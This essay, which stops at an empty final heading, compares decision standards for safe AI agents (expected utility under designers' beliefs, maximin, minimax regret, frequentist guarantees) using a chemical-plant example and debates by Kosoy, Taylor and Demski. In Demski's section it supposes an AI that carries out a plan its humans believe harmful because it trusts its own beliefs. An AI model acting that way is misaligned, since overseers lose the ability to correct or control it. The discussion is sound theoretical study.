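# Designer-belief optimality and worst-case guarantees as standards for safe agents

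## What are the standards being compared?

An artificial agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, usually repeatedly and without a person approving each one. Its designers rarely know in full how the world will respond to it, so before switching it on they need some test of whether its behaviour is good enough. One such test is designer-belief optimality, in which the designers assign probabilities to the ways the world could be, and the agent passes if no other behaviour has a higher expected value under those probabilities. Another is a worst-case guarantee, for which the designers list the ways the world could be, without assigning probabilities, and look for a bound on the agent's performance that holds in all of them.

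A frequentist guarantee, used in statistics, lies somewhere between these two standards. It allows a procedure to fail, but only with a small stated probability, which must hold whichever of the listed possibilities is true. The designers' choice of standard matters much more when mistakes are rare and ruinous than when they are minor. If a mistake is rare and ruinous, whether an agent passes may depend on a small probability that nobody knows very well.

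### Agents, environments and a chemical plant

The designers are the people who build an agent and decide whether to run it. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and what its actions lead to. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of observations, including unexpected ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software behind an energy grid. The grid and everyone connected to it are part of the environment, and the policy determines how the agent changes the code after each log entry, test result or request.

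A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the designers prefer. For an agent that runs for a long time, this number is usually a sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Uncertainty about what will happen within an environment is separate from uncertainty about which environment is the real one. $V(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, averaged over chance events within that environment. A prior is a probability distribution over environments that someone has before the agent sees any data. AI researchers often read it as the agent's own initial beliefs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, read it as the designers' beliefs, because the designers chose the agent's prior, which makes it part of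 what is being evaluated. On their account, the designers may be unsure about the facts and about how to write down what they already know or want.

An example shows how the standards differ. An agent runs batches in a chemical plant, and each batch has a hidden fault with probability $p$. A new procedure yields a payoff of 10 on a sound batch and −1000 on a faulty one. The standard procedure yields 6 either way. The agent can ask an engineer, who reveals whether the batch is faulty, but asking lowers the payoff by 1. After asking, the agent uses the new procedure on a sound batch and the standard one on a faulty batch.

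| Option | Sound batch | Faulty batch |
|---|---|---|
| New procedure | 10 | −1000 |
| Standard procedure | 6 | 6 |
| Ask the engineer | 9 | 5 |

No option is at least as good as another in both columns, so common sense alone does not settle the matter.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, vehicle crashes and society-wide disasters. A model can represent such harm as a very large loss, like the −1000 in the table, which cancels the earnings from about 167 standard batches. It can also use a trap, meaning an action that permanently forfeits a large share of the value the agent could still have attained. A faulty batch is a large loss if the plant reopens the next day, but running it is a trap if it levels the plant, because no later policy can earn anything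 there. The size of the forfeited share depends partly on discounting. Losing a factory barely matters under a utility function that counts only the next hour.

It is surprisingly hard to say how bad an outcome has to be before it counts. Marklund and colleagues argue that distance from the best possible result is a poor guide, since a policy can fall well short of the best and still help. Distance from the worst possible result is no better in their view, because only a capable and malicious agent would bring that about, and the usual worry is an agent that wrecks things as a by-product. Their own scale has two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designers get if they deploy no agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that bears no relation to what the designers want (formally, one that is independent of their reward function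 and has the simplest distribution). Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the plant example, the baseline is 6. If we use −1000 for the orthogonal value, the halfway mark is −497. The definition applies to expected performance under the prior, and the new procedure's expected performance falls to −497 only when the chance of a fault reaches about 50%. A policy with a one-in-2,000 chance of disaster can therefore count as not catastrophic, which may not match what a safety engineer means by the word.

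### Expected utility under the designers' prior

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the class of environments the designers consider and $w(\nu)$ the probability they give to each. The belief-based standard asks for a policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{E}} w(\nu)\,V(\pi,\nu).$$

A policy is Bayes-optimal for the prior $w$ if it maximizes expected return averaged over environments, with each environment weighted by its probability under $w$. It is designer-belief optimal when $w$ is what the designers actually believe. Because of the weighting, small gains in probable environments can outweigh a terrible result in an improbable one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which builds an agent around such a policy, states explicitly that the policy is optimal for the prior mixture and not for the true, unknown environment.

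The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* hands control to a trusted policy, called the mentor, whenever the value the agent expects drops too low.

Suppose the plant's designers believe that $p$ is 1 in 2,000. The new procedure has expected utility $10 - 1010p = 9.495$. Asking has $9 - 4p = 8.998$, and the standard procedure has 6. Designers who go by expected utility run the new procedure and leave the engineer alone. The two expressions are equal when

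$$10 - 1010p = 9 - 4p, \quad\text{that is, } p = \tfrac{1}{1006}.$$

Above that belief, asking is better until $p$ passes 3/4, when faults are so common that the standard procedure is best. The engineer's answer is worth $1006p$ to the designers. When $p$ is 1 in 2,000, that is 0.503, which is less than the 1 the engineer charges.

Well-known arguments from consistent choice support averaging in this way. Still, the switching point is only about twice the stated belief, and a team that had guessed 1 in 1,000 would have asked.

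### Maximin and minimax regret

Some designers will not find any single prior credible. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes two rules that economists use in that position, when they can list the possible states of the world but cannot put probabilities on them. (A compromise is to keep a whole set of distributions, a credal set.) Maximin chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad:

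$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{E}} V(\pi,\nu).$$

The bound covers every environment in the class, and an improbable one counts as much as a probable one. The worst payoffs in the plant are −1000 for the new procedure, 6 for the standard one and 5 for asking, so the standard procedure is the maximin choice. It yields 3 less than asking on every sound batch and 1 more on a faulty one.

Minimax regret starts from a different quantity. The regret of a policy is its shortfall from the best policy for the environment it is actually in:

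$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\nu) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\nu) - V(\pi,\nu).$$

The rule picks the policy whose largest regret over $\mathcal{E}$ is smallest. The best available payoff is 10 on a sound batch and 6 on a faulty one. Asking falls at most 1 short of the best payoff in either case, so the rule picks asking.

| Option | Expected utility at $p$ = 1/2,000 | Worst payoff | Regret, sound batch | Regret, faulty batch | Largest regret |
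|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New procedure | 9.495 | −1000 | 0 | 1006 | 1006 |
| Standard procedure | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ask the engineer | 8.998 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So three respectable rules give three different answers. *Great Expectations. Part II*, a paper on the theory of decision rules, treats it as well known that the three disagree in general, so this example is not unusual.

How cautious maximin is depends heavily on the class of environments. The table treats "sound" and "faulty" as the two environments. If the environment is instead the value of $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, all the answers stay the same. But if the designers can rule out any $p$ above 1 in 500, the worst expected payoffs are 7.98 for the new procedure, 8.992 for asking and 6 for the standard procedure, so maximin favours asking. If they can rule out anything above 1 in 2,000, it favours the new procedure. This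 is because a faulty batch is now a chance outcome within an environment, and maximin does not protect against such outcomes.

Minimax regret also handles catastrophe oddly, because it balances a disaster against forgone profit like any other shortfall. Manski shows that a planner who uses minimax regret to split a population between two treatments will give each treatment to some people. If the plant had no engineer and ran many batches with the same unknown $p$, then by Manski's formula the designers should put 4 of every 1,010 batches through the new procedure, although each of those would lose 1000 in the worst environment.

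Maximin cannot rank actions when some environment is hopeless. A commenter on Steinhardt's *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012), an essay on statistical method, observed that there is at least one possible world where everybody dies whatever anyone does. That world sets the same worst case for every action, so all actions tie under maximin. Every policy has zero regret in such a world, so it doesn't affect which policy minimax regret selects.

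Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found much the same thing in trained agents. A simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that nearly always lay in one corner. Training for the highest average score could produce a mouse that ran to the corner and ignored the cheese, because mazes that exposed the mistake were too rare to affect the average much. Training on mazes that an adversary chose to maximise regret worked better, though not perfectly, but training failed when the adversary chose mazes to minimise the score. For most training mixtures, the mouse could not reach the cheese in around 80% of the adversary's stock of mazes, so every policy scored zero in them and the mouse could learn nothing from them.

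Learning theorists also use regret to describe how an agent improves over time, and a typical theorem shows that average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent can meet this standard and still make any number of serious mistakes, as long as the average comes down. Such theorems usually assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, in other words, that there are no traps.

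### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A frequentist guarantee on an agent's performance has the form

$$P_{\nu}(U \ge u) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{for every } \nu\in\mathcal{E},$$

where $U$ is the utility the agent actually gets, $u$ is the level the designers require, and $\delta$ is the failure probability they will tolerate. Other guarantees put a different event inside the brackets, such as "no catastrophe occurs" or "the estimate is close to the truth". The probability ranges over luck within one environment, including which data a learning procedure happens to see. It does not range over environments. The familiar case is a 95% confidence interval: whatever the true value is, at least 95% of the data sets that the world might have produced would lead to an interval containing it.

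In the plant, suppose the environment is the true value of $p$ and a batch must avoid the loss of 1000 with probability at least 0.999. The standard procedure and asking both meet this requirement at every $p$ from 0 to 1. The new procedure meets it only if the designers can rule out every $p$ above 1 in 1,000. This kind of guarantee determines which options are acceptable but doesn't rank them, so the designers need another rule to choose between those that meet it. If they used expected utility, they would choose asking.

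It also matters whether the guarantee covers a batch or a whole run. With a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fault, the new procedure passes the test on each batch, but the chance of at least one fault over 2,000 independent batches is about 63%. Plaut and colleagues account for this by multiplying the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get its chance of avoiding it over the whole run.

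Steinhardt distinguishes guaranteed performance from optimising for the worst case, which people often conflate. Performance is guaranteed if the designers can be confident, before the algorithm runs, that it will reach some threshold. In an example from the discussion of the essay, one policy yields 1 in the worst case, another yields 2, and the task requires 3. Optimising for the worst case selects the policy that yields 2, but neither policy guarantees 3, so the designers have to find a better policy or another valid assumption.

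The plant has the same problem if its owners need at least 7 from every batch. Maximin still selects the standard procedure, which yields 6 and so never meets the requirement. The other two options fall short whenever there is a fault. If the designers can establish that $p$ is at most 1 in 1,000, both the new procedure and asking yield at least 7 with probability at least 0.999. But when they fail, asking yields 5 and the new procedure loses 1000. The guarantee does not distinguish between these failures, whereas regret takes their size into account. Manski has proved that, in a choice between two treatments, regret equals the probability of choosing wrongly times the size of the resulting loss. A guarantee covers catastrophe only if the designers set the threshold at catastrophe.

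### What every standard takes for granted

Each standard starts from a list of possibilities. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and the designers' list must also include the true environment. Manski calls the list one of "known unknowns" and says that decision theory does not try to deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. Plaut and colleagues criticize Bayesian methods in particular for needing a prior that contains the true model of the world or a good approximation to it.

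Suppose the plant's designers forgot that the engineer can miss a fault. When that happens, asking leads the agent to use the new procedure on a faulty batch, and the payoff is −1001. Including this case raises the largest regret of asking from 1 to 1007, so minimax regret now favours the standard procedure. If the designers think the engineer misses 1 fault in 100, the expected utility of asking falls only from 8.998 to 8.993. One overlooked possibility can therefore change a worst-case recommendation while barely changing expected utility. Whether that counts for or against using expected utility depends on how much one trusts the 1 in 100 estimate.

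A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), argues that someone who claims a guarantee for one method and denies it to another is really claiming to have made an extra assumption. For the standards here, the assumptions are these:

| Standard | Requirement | What the average or bound ranges over | Main assumptions | Choice in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
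| Expected utility | Highest average utility under the designers' prior | Listed environments, weighted by belief | The prior is credible and gives the truth some weight | New procedure, at $p$ = 1/2,000 |
| Maximin | Best worst-case utility | Every listed environment, however improbable | The list contains the truth and no hopeless case that swamps the rest | Standard procedure |
| Minimax regret | Smallest worst-case shortfall | Every listed environment, each against its own best policy | The list contains the truth, and the designers can work out the best result in each environment | Ask the engineer |
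| Frequentist guarantee | Failure probability of at most $\delta$ | Luck within an environment, for every listed environment | The list contains the truth, and the model of luck is right | Standard procedure or asking, if failure means losing 1000 and $p$ could be anything |

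## Why judge an agent by its designers' beliefs?

Designers who have built an agent can run it, run a different one or run nothing, and they have to choose without knowing which environment is the real one. The case for designer-belief optimality starts from this choice. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions acts as though maximising expected utility under some prior. If the designers' choices meet those conditions, judging agents by any rule other than expected utility under that prior will sometimes lead them to run an agent that they themselves expect to do worse.

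### What consistent choice requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the basic theorem in the 1940s. It assumes four axioms about how a person ranks lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Someone who follows maximin, judging each lottery by its worst possible outcome, satisfies two of the four.

| Axiom | Requirement | Maximin over outcomes |
|---|---|---|
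| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Satisfies it |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Satisfies it |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Violates it |
| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of a third lottery C replaces part of each | Violates it |

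A ranking satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the person prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_L[u] > \mathbb{E}_M[u].$$

Continuity matters a lot for catastrophe because it implies that a small enough chance of disaster can be worth taking. With the chemical plant's payoffs, a gamble between 10 and −1000 is as good as a certain 6 when the chance of −1000 is 4 in 1,010, or about 1 in 253. A person who judges by the worst outcome denies that any chance of disaster is small enough. Plenty of people talk this way about catastrophes, but the rule is hard to live by, because the standard procedure presumably has some minute chance of ending in an explosion too. Once the designers include that chance in the table, a maximin chooser no longer has any reason to prefer the standard procedure to the new one.

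Designers can avoid this by treating the unknown fault rate $p$ as the environment and averaging over chance outcomes for each value of $p$. Maximin then satisfies continuity, but it still violates independence.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that does not assume known probabilities. Savage's chooser picks between acts, where an act assigns a result to every possible state of the world. A policy is an act in this sense, because it leads to some result in each environment. The central axiom is the sure-thing principle: a choice between two acts should depend only on the states in which their results differ. Savage also assumed that

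- the person can rank all acts, and is not indifferent between all of them;
- the ranking of results does not change from state to state;
- which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize;
- the states divide so finely that changing the result on one small enough piece never reverses a strict preference (this requires infinitely many states).

Savage used these axioms, and a technical one for acts with infinitely many results, to derive a utility function $u$ and a single probability distribution $P$ such that the person prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$. The person need not have any probabilities in mind, because their choices determine them.

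Maximin conflicts with the sure-thing principle in the plant. Suppose a power cut might interrupt a batch and lead to the same payoff whatever the agent is doing. If that payoff is 6, maximin ranks the standard procedure above asking the engineer, because their worst payoffs are 6 and 5 respectively. If it is −20, both have a worst payoff of −20, so maximin ranks them equally. The payoff in a power cut therefore changes the ranking, even though the agent's choice doesn't affect that payoff.

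The power cut does not affect minimax regret, since no option has any regret there. But minimax regret violates a different condition, that the ranking of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Savage took this condition for granted by ranking acts once and for all. Suppose the plant can also scrap a batch and claim on its insurance, for a payoff of 12 if the batch was faulty and −50 if it was sound. The best payoff on a faulty batch is now 12, so the largest regret of asking rises from 1 to 7 and that of the standard procedure from 4 to 6. Adding the option to scrap therefore switches the minimax regret choice from asking to the standard procedure, even though scrapping would never be chosen itself, because its largest regret is 60.

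Someone committed to a worst-case rule can accept these results and reject the axiom. Some decision theorists reject the sure-thing principle because it rules out disliking unknown probabilities more than known ones. I think the menu example is the more awkward of the two for worst-case rules, because it's hard to see why an insurance claim that nobody wants to make should determine whether to call the engineer.

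### From some prior to the designers' prior

Neither theorem determines which prior is good. Someone who is sure that every batch is faulty and someone who is sure that none is can both satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Getting from the theorems to designer-belief optimality requires the further premise that designers should choose by what they actually believe. This premise is modest, because a team that puts the chance of a fault at 1 in 2,000 but runs the standard procedure to satisfy a worst-case rule gives up, by its own estimate, an expected 3.495 on every batch.

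A critic who says the team should not trust its figure of 1 in 2,000 may be right, but is criticising the team's belief. If the criticism persuades the team, its belief changes and its choice may change too. Suppose the team now gives equal weight to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. The higher figure alone would favour asking, but for a single batch the two average out to 3 in 4,000. That is still below the switching point of 1 in 1,006, so the team should run the new procedure. Under Savage's theorem, the team's doubt about which figure is right has no further effect on the choice.

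This makes the argument much more convincing for some teams than for others. Engineers with records of 100,000 similar batches have a probability worth acting on. If someone made up the 1 in 2,000 to fill in a form, the axioms still require the team to treat it, or some other single number, exactly as they would treat a probability based on records.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald, another statistician, reached a similar conclusion in the 1940s without any axioms about preference. Wald compared decision rules, which turn data into actions, by their expected loss in each environment. Write $R(\theta,\delta)$ for the expected loss of rule $\delta$ in environment $\theta$. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any environment and lower in at least one. Suppose that there are finitely many environments, that the designers may choose between rules at random,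 and that the set of achievable expected losses is closed and bounded below. Then every undominated rule minimises

$$\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\,R(\theta,\delta)$$

for some prior $w$, and one of these rules dominates any rule that is not undominated. This is the complete class theorem. In the other direction, a rule that minimises the sum is certain to be undominated if $w$ gives every environment some weight.

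In the proof, each rule is a point with one coordinate per environment, and random mixtures of rules fill in the space between the points. An undominated rule lies on the edge of the resulting shape, where a flat surface can touch the shape without cutting into it. The tilt of that surface gives the weights $w$.

The theorem needs further conditions when there are infinitely many environments. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an informal essay on the limits of Bayesian theory, lists the usual ones as a compact set of possibilities (roughly, closed and bounded) and a convex loss, or something similar. It says that in most cases, rules built on improper priors, whose weights add up to infinity, are also undominated. The essay also says nobody knows whether such theorems have much force in problems too rich to describe with a finite list of parameters. An agent operating in the real world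 faces a problem of that kind.

In the plant, the theorem rules out very little. Tossing a coin between the new procedure and the standard one yields an average of 8 on a sound batch and −497 on a faulty one. Asking yields 9 and 5, so it dominates the coin toss. But the new procedure, asking and the standard procedure are all undominated, and each is best for some prior. An advocate of designer beliefs can argue that designers who choose the standard procedure by maximin are acting as if at least three batches in four were faulty, and that they owe some explanation if they don't believe that.

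The theorem does not help them choose between the three, however. Steinhardt (2014) raised this objection in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. Steinhardt compares being undominated to being at a local optimum, where no small change is an improvement but a much better option may exist elsewhere. Steinhardt would prefer a rule that is close to the global optimum, even if it is not a local optimum itself. For example, an agent that asks the engineer and then wastes 0.1 on paperwork is dominated, because asking without the paperwork is always better. But if one batch in ten is faulty, this agent still earns 8.5 on average, while the undominated new procedure loses 91.

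*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds the case of an estimator that ignores its data. A team that reports a fault rate of 1 in 2,000 whatever the records show is often using an undominated rule, because no other rule can beat it if the true rate is exactly 1 in 2,000. The problem becomes extreme for very broad classes of environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is undominated in the class of all computable environments.

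Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI and a defender of Bayesian reasoning, answered Steinhardt in the comments. He conceded that, of the theorems he relied on, he understood the complete class theorem least, and that it probably had little to do with his real reasons for favoring Bayesian reasoning. He said he could accept that the theorem shows only an unfair kind of superiority, but he did not think Steinhardt had shown this. A plan to buy the winning lottery ticket is superior in this unfair way, because it beats any sensible plan but no one could have found it in advance. Yudkowsky pointed instead to von Neumann and Morgenstern. He held that beliefs have to guide actions, and he had little patience with methods, such as confidence intervals, that do not give probabilities an agent can act on.

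Steinhardt replied that the same objection applies to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it also permits many bad rules. He added that minimax rules, too, tell an agent what to do and have useful properties.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed in the same way about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who buys a bet for 0.60 that returns 1 if a batch is faulty, and a bet for 0.60 that returns 1 if it is sound, pays 1.20 and gets back 1. Only people whose betting odds obey the laws of probability are immune. Yudkowsky thought a method that permits Dutch books must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. Steinhardt compared this worry to stopping a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars and insisting on a check that no subset of its trades could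 lose money.

Yudkowsky's test assumes good prior knowledge, and Steinhardt asked where a good rule comes from when nobody has such knowledge. Steinhardt's account of what the theorem establishes seems right. But the objection is weaker against designer-belief optimality than against Bayesian methods in general, because the standard specifies a prior, although this makes it only as good as the designers' beliefs.

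### Two buttons

Guarantees that hold across environments would avoid this dependence on belief, if designers could get them. In 2018 two AI alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, debated whether this was possible. Kosoy had proposed a research programme that would define intelligence by regret bounds, which are proven limits on an agent's regret in every environment of some broad class. If the agent's rewards reflect what people want, such a bound is also, to some extent, a guarantee of alignment. But because of traps, no agent can bring its average regret towards zero in every computable environment.

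Kosoy suggested that humanity has survived because its environment is fairly forgiving: one person or a small group can't easily lead everyone into a trap, so history resembles a long series of trials, each about one lifetime long. Taylor disagreed, arguing that people had to think ahead to avoid disaster from nuclear weapons and from CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nobody can learn about nuclear deterrence by trial and error, Taylor pointed out. Kosoy replied that the world only has to be one where people learn enough at each stage to handle the dangers of the next, and that we already know enough not to try nuclear war.

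Taylor then turned to posterior sampling, a learning method that Kosoy had mentioned. An agent using it picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, perhaps because war would eliminate other destructive technologies. Each time it picked a hypothesis, it would have a 5% chance of starting a war. If that probability never changed, war would be more likely than not within 14 picks. An agent that maximised expected utility would weigh the 5% chance that war is beneficial against the 95% chance that it isn't, and would not start one. Kosoy expected the sampling agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis early, before acting on it.

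To show why some assumption about the environment is unavoidable, Kosoy described a panel with two buttons, A and B. One leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the only way to find out which is to press one. An agent that presses neither within a minute goes to hell.

Let heaven be worth 1 and hell 0. In environment $X$ button A leads to heaven, and in environment $Y$ button B does. A policy that presses A with probability $q$, and B otherwise, has an expected value of $q$ in $X$ and $1-q$ in $Y$. The best policy for each environment gets 1, so the regrets are $1-q$ and $q$, and

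$$\max\{1-q,\;q\} \ge \tfrac12.$$

Tossing a fair coin achieves 1/2, which is the best possible. If the panel came back every day with the buttons unchanged, the agent would know which button to choose after one press. Tossing a coin on the first day would then give a total expected regret of 1/2, or only $1/(2N)$ per day over $N$ days. An agent that gets only one press can't use what it learns from it.

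Kosoy concluded that no class of environments with a useful regret bound can contain both $X$ and $Y$, and asked Taylor what assumption would exclude one of them. To Taylor, the obvious answer was to exclude neither, give up on performing well in every environment, and instead maximise expected utility under a fixed, well-chosen prior. Regret bounds suit limited problems where mistakes are tolerable, but not the problem of steering a civilisation.

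Taylor's model was AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by expected utility under a prior over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. (*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* proves that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense.) At the panel, designers who are 90% confident in button A should have their agent press it, because the expected value is 0.9, against 0.5 for the coin toss. If they are wrong, the agent incurs the worst-case regret of 1, the largest possible.

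### Can an agent rely on a good prior?

Kosoy had two main objections to giving up regret bounds. The first was that even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy seems computationally feasible only for certain classes of environments, such as some without traps, although Kosoy had no proof of this. The second was that an agent's competence in our world should not be a coincidence. An agent that does well only on average, under some prior, might do badly in our world. Human minds evolved in a fairly narrow range of conditions, yet humans later went to the moon. This is easier to explain if intelligence works in most environments than if it works only on average.

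Taylor answered that evolution tries out many priors and keeps those that work, so it is no coincidence that an animal has a good one. Kosoy objected that simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds because of "Bayesian paranoia". For example, an agent that thinks lifting its left arm might well send it to hell will never lift the arm, so it will never learn otherwise.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose lifting the arm brings a gain of $g$ per day for the rest of the agent's life if it is harmless, and a loss of $L$ per day if it leads to hell. An agent that gives hell a probability of $\varepsilon$ lifts its arm only if

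$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g > \varepsilon L.$$

A longer life does not help, because it increases both sides equally. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description, a hell hypothesis ten bits longer than the ordinary one has 1/1,024 of its weight. The agent keeps its arm down whenever $L$ is more than 1,024 times $g$, a condition that a hell hypothesis can easily meet. Since the agent never lifts its arm, it never sees any evidence that would lower $\varepsilon$.

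Kosoy took this as a sign that rationality includes a degree of optimism. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough to be sure that they would not destroy the world, but they went ahead and were fine. This track record is limited as evidence, because nobody would be around to discuss it if the experiments had destroyed the world.

Paranoia is also a greater problem for a generic simple prior than for the beliefs of actual designers, who know that lifting an arm is harmless. Taylor made the related point that the people who build an AI choose its code, including its prior, because they expect the result to be useful, and so play the role that evolution played for animals. But designers can also be paranoid about things nobody has tried, and Taylor acknowledged that specifying the right prior directly looks hard. Taylor also came to accept part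 of Kosoy's argument, namely that there must be some explanation for why any simple prior does well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory alone does not provide one for agents with limited computing power.

Kosoy raised another difficulty, which affects regret bounds themselves. Whether the panel contains a trap depends on whether the uncertainty is between environments or inside one. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven. Then there is one environment instead of two, and every press has an expected value of 1/2, so no policy can do better and regret is zero. The panel no longer contains a trap, but the agent's chance of going to hell is the same as when $X$ and $Y$ were separate environments with a probability of 1/2 each.

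Expected utility is 1/2 under either description. This is a reason to judge agents by their designers' beliefs, because designers who disagree about which uncertainties are in the world and which are their own will still agree about which agent to run. The distinction does matter for agent designs that use the probabilities of individual hypotheses and not just the overall prediction.

Kosoy and Taylor still disagreed at the end of the exchange. Kosoy continued to see regret bounds as part of what intelligence means, and restated the research programme in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Taylor objected only to the idea that an algorithm designed for environments where mistakes are recoverable would be safe to run in the real world, not to the research itself.

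### How much risk the standard accepts

An agent that presses button A on 90% confidence is designer-belief optimal, and it has a 10% chance of ending up in hell. The standard does not limit the probability of catastrophe. It guarantees only that no available policy offers a better balance of risk and reward, judged by the designers' beliefs and values.

Over a long run this can permit a lot of risk. With a fault rate of 1 in 2,000, the optimal agent in the plant uses the new procedure on every batch. Over 1,000 independent batches, the chance of at least one disaster is

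$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000} \approx 39\%.$$

Asking the engineer every time would bring the 39% to zero and lower the expected total only from 9,495 to 8,998. Designers who are appalled by the 39% have probably given the agent the wrong payoff for a disaster. At −1,000, one disaster lowers the total by about as much as the engineer's fees for the whole run. If they think a disaster is worse than −1,994, the optimal agent asks.

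The answer also changes if a faulty batch destroys the plant, because the agent would then lose its future earnings. For most of a 1,000-batch run, it asks. But as the run nears its end, the agent has less to lose. Once the expected value of the remaining batches falls below 994, the new procedure again has the higher expected utility, and the agent uses it for the last 108 batches, with about a 5% chance of destroying the plant. Designers who want the plant to survive the run have to include that in the utility function.

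## Should the agent act on its designers' beliefs or on its own?

Designers choose an agent before it runs, but the agent then collects data and may come to know far more than they do. Suppose it also learns exactly what they value. It could pursue those values using its own probabilities, which may be better informed, or the designers'. The usual approach to value learning, in which an AI infers what people want and then tries to bring it about, uses the AI's probabilities, while designer-belief optimality uses the designers'.

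### Human values with human probabilities

Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues for using the humans' probabilities. Let $P_H$ and $U_H$ be the humans' probability and utility functions, $P_R$ the AI's probability function, and $R(e)$ the action the AI takes when its information is $e$. A value learner chooses

$$R(e)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s}P_R\big(s\mid R(e)=a\big)\,U_H(s),$$

where $s$ ranges over complete descriptions of the world. A policy-aligned agent chooses

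$$R(e)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s}P_H\big(s\mid R(e)=a\big)\,U_H(s).$$

Demski first called this idea policy approval. Both formulas condition on the AI taking action $a$ whenever its information is $e$, so they score a rule of behaviour, or policy. Demski took this feature from updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looks best according to its own fixed prior. Demski replaces that prior with the humans' beliefs.

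One argument for the change is that a person's choices alone are not enough to separate their beliefs from their values. In Demski's example, an agent that wants to maximise love appears to ignore evidence that love isn't real. It may think a loveless universe is extremely improbable, or it may not care what happens in one, and both explanations predict the same choices. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability distribution only by assuming that a result is worth the same in every state. A value learner has to separate human beliefs from values, whereas a policy-aligned agent needs only the combination.

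Demski also gives three cases in which an AI that knows $U_H$ perfectly still does something the humans would not want:

- A reliable predictor asks for a small payment if some obscure digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor rewards anyone who would have paid. Humans who don't know the digit want their AI to be a payer, but an AI with a million digits of pi in memory knows that the digit is odd and refuses.
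- An AI with a very broad prior gives some alien world more weight than ours. It agrees to promote alien values here in return for help with human values there.
- The AI thinks a plan will do a lot of good, the humans think it will do a lot of harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. The value learner carries out the plan, and the policy-aligned agent doesn't.

The first two cases depend on contested ideas in decision theory, and Demski accepts that the first will not persuade anyone who thinks one should refuse to pay. The third depends only on a disagreement and a deadline. Demski concedes that a value learner might act to avoid such a standoff, because people want a say in big decisions about their future.

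### The lottery ticket

A commenter on the post objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, unaware that it knows them, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's beliefs about lotteries. An owner who thinks those beliefs are well calibrated will like the policy of buying when the AI is sure, while an owner who thinks they are unreliable has no reason to want the ticket. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, also disagreed with the post but suspected a misunderstanding. Shah read it as arguing for copying what humans do rather than learning what they want, which would be a mistake when the AI knows things that they don't.

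The lottery is a weak example for the objectors, because the owner needs very little trust in the AI's judgment to want it to buy a ticket. If a ticket costs 1 and the prize is a million, the owner should want the AI to buy as long as it is right more than one time in a million when it is certain of winning.

Demski also raised the harder case of an AI that has exactly the right beliefs about the universe but cannot justify them. Demski argued that humans would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably shut it down as overconfident. The commenter would have been happy with it if it also had the right utility function, but did not think it could be built in practice. For designers, Demski's position seems stronger, because they can select an agent for its true beliefs only if they can recognise those beliefs as true, and in that case their own beliefs already favour the agent.

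### What an alarm changes

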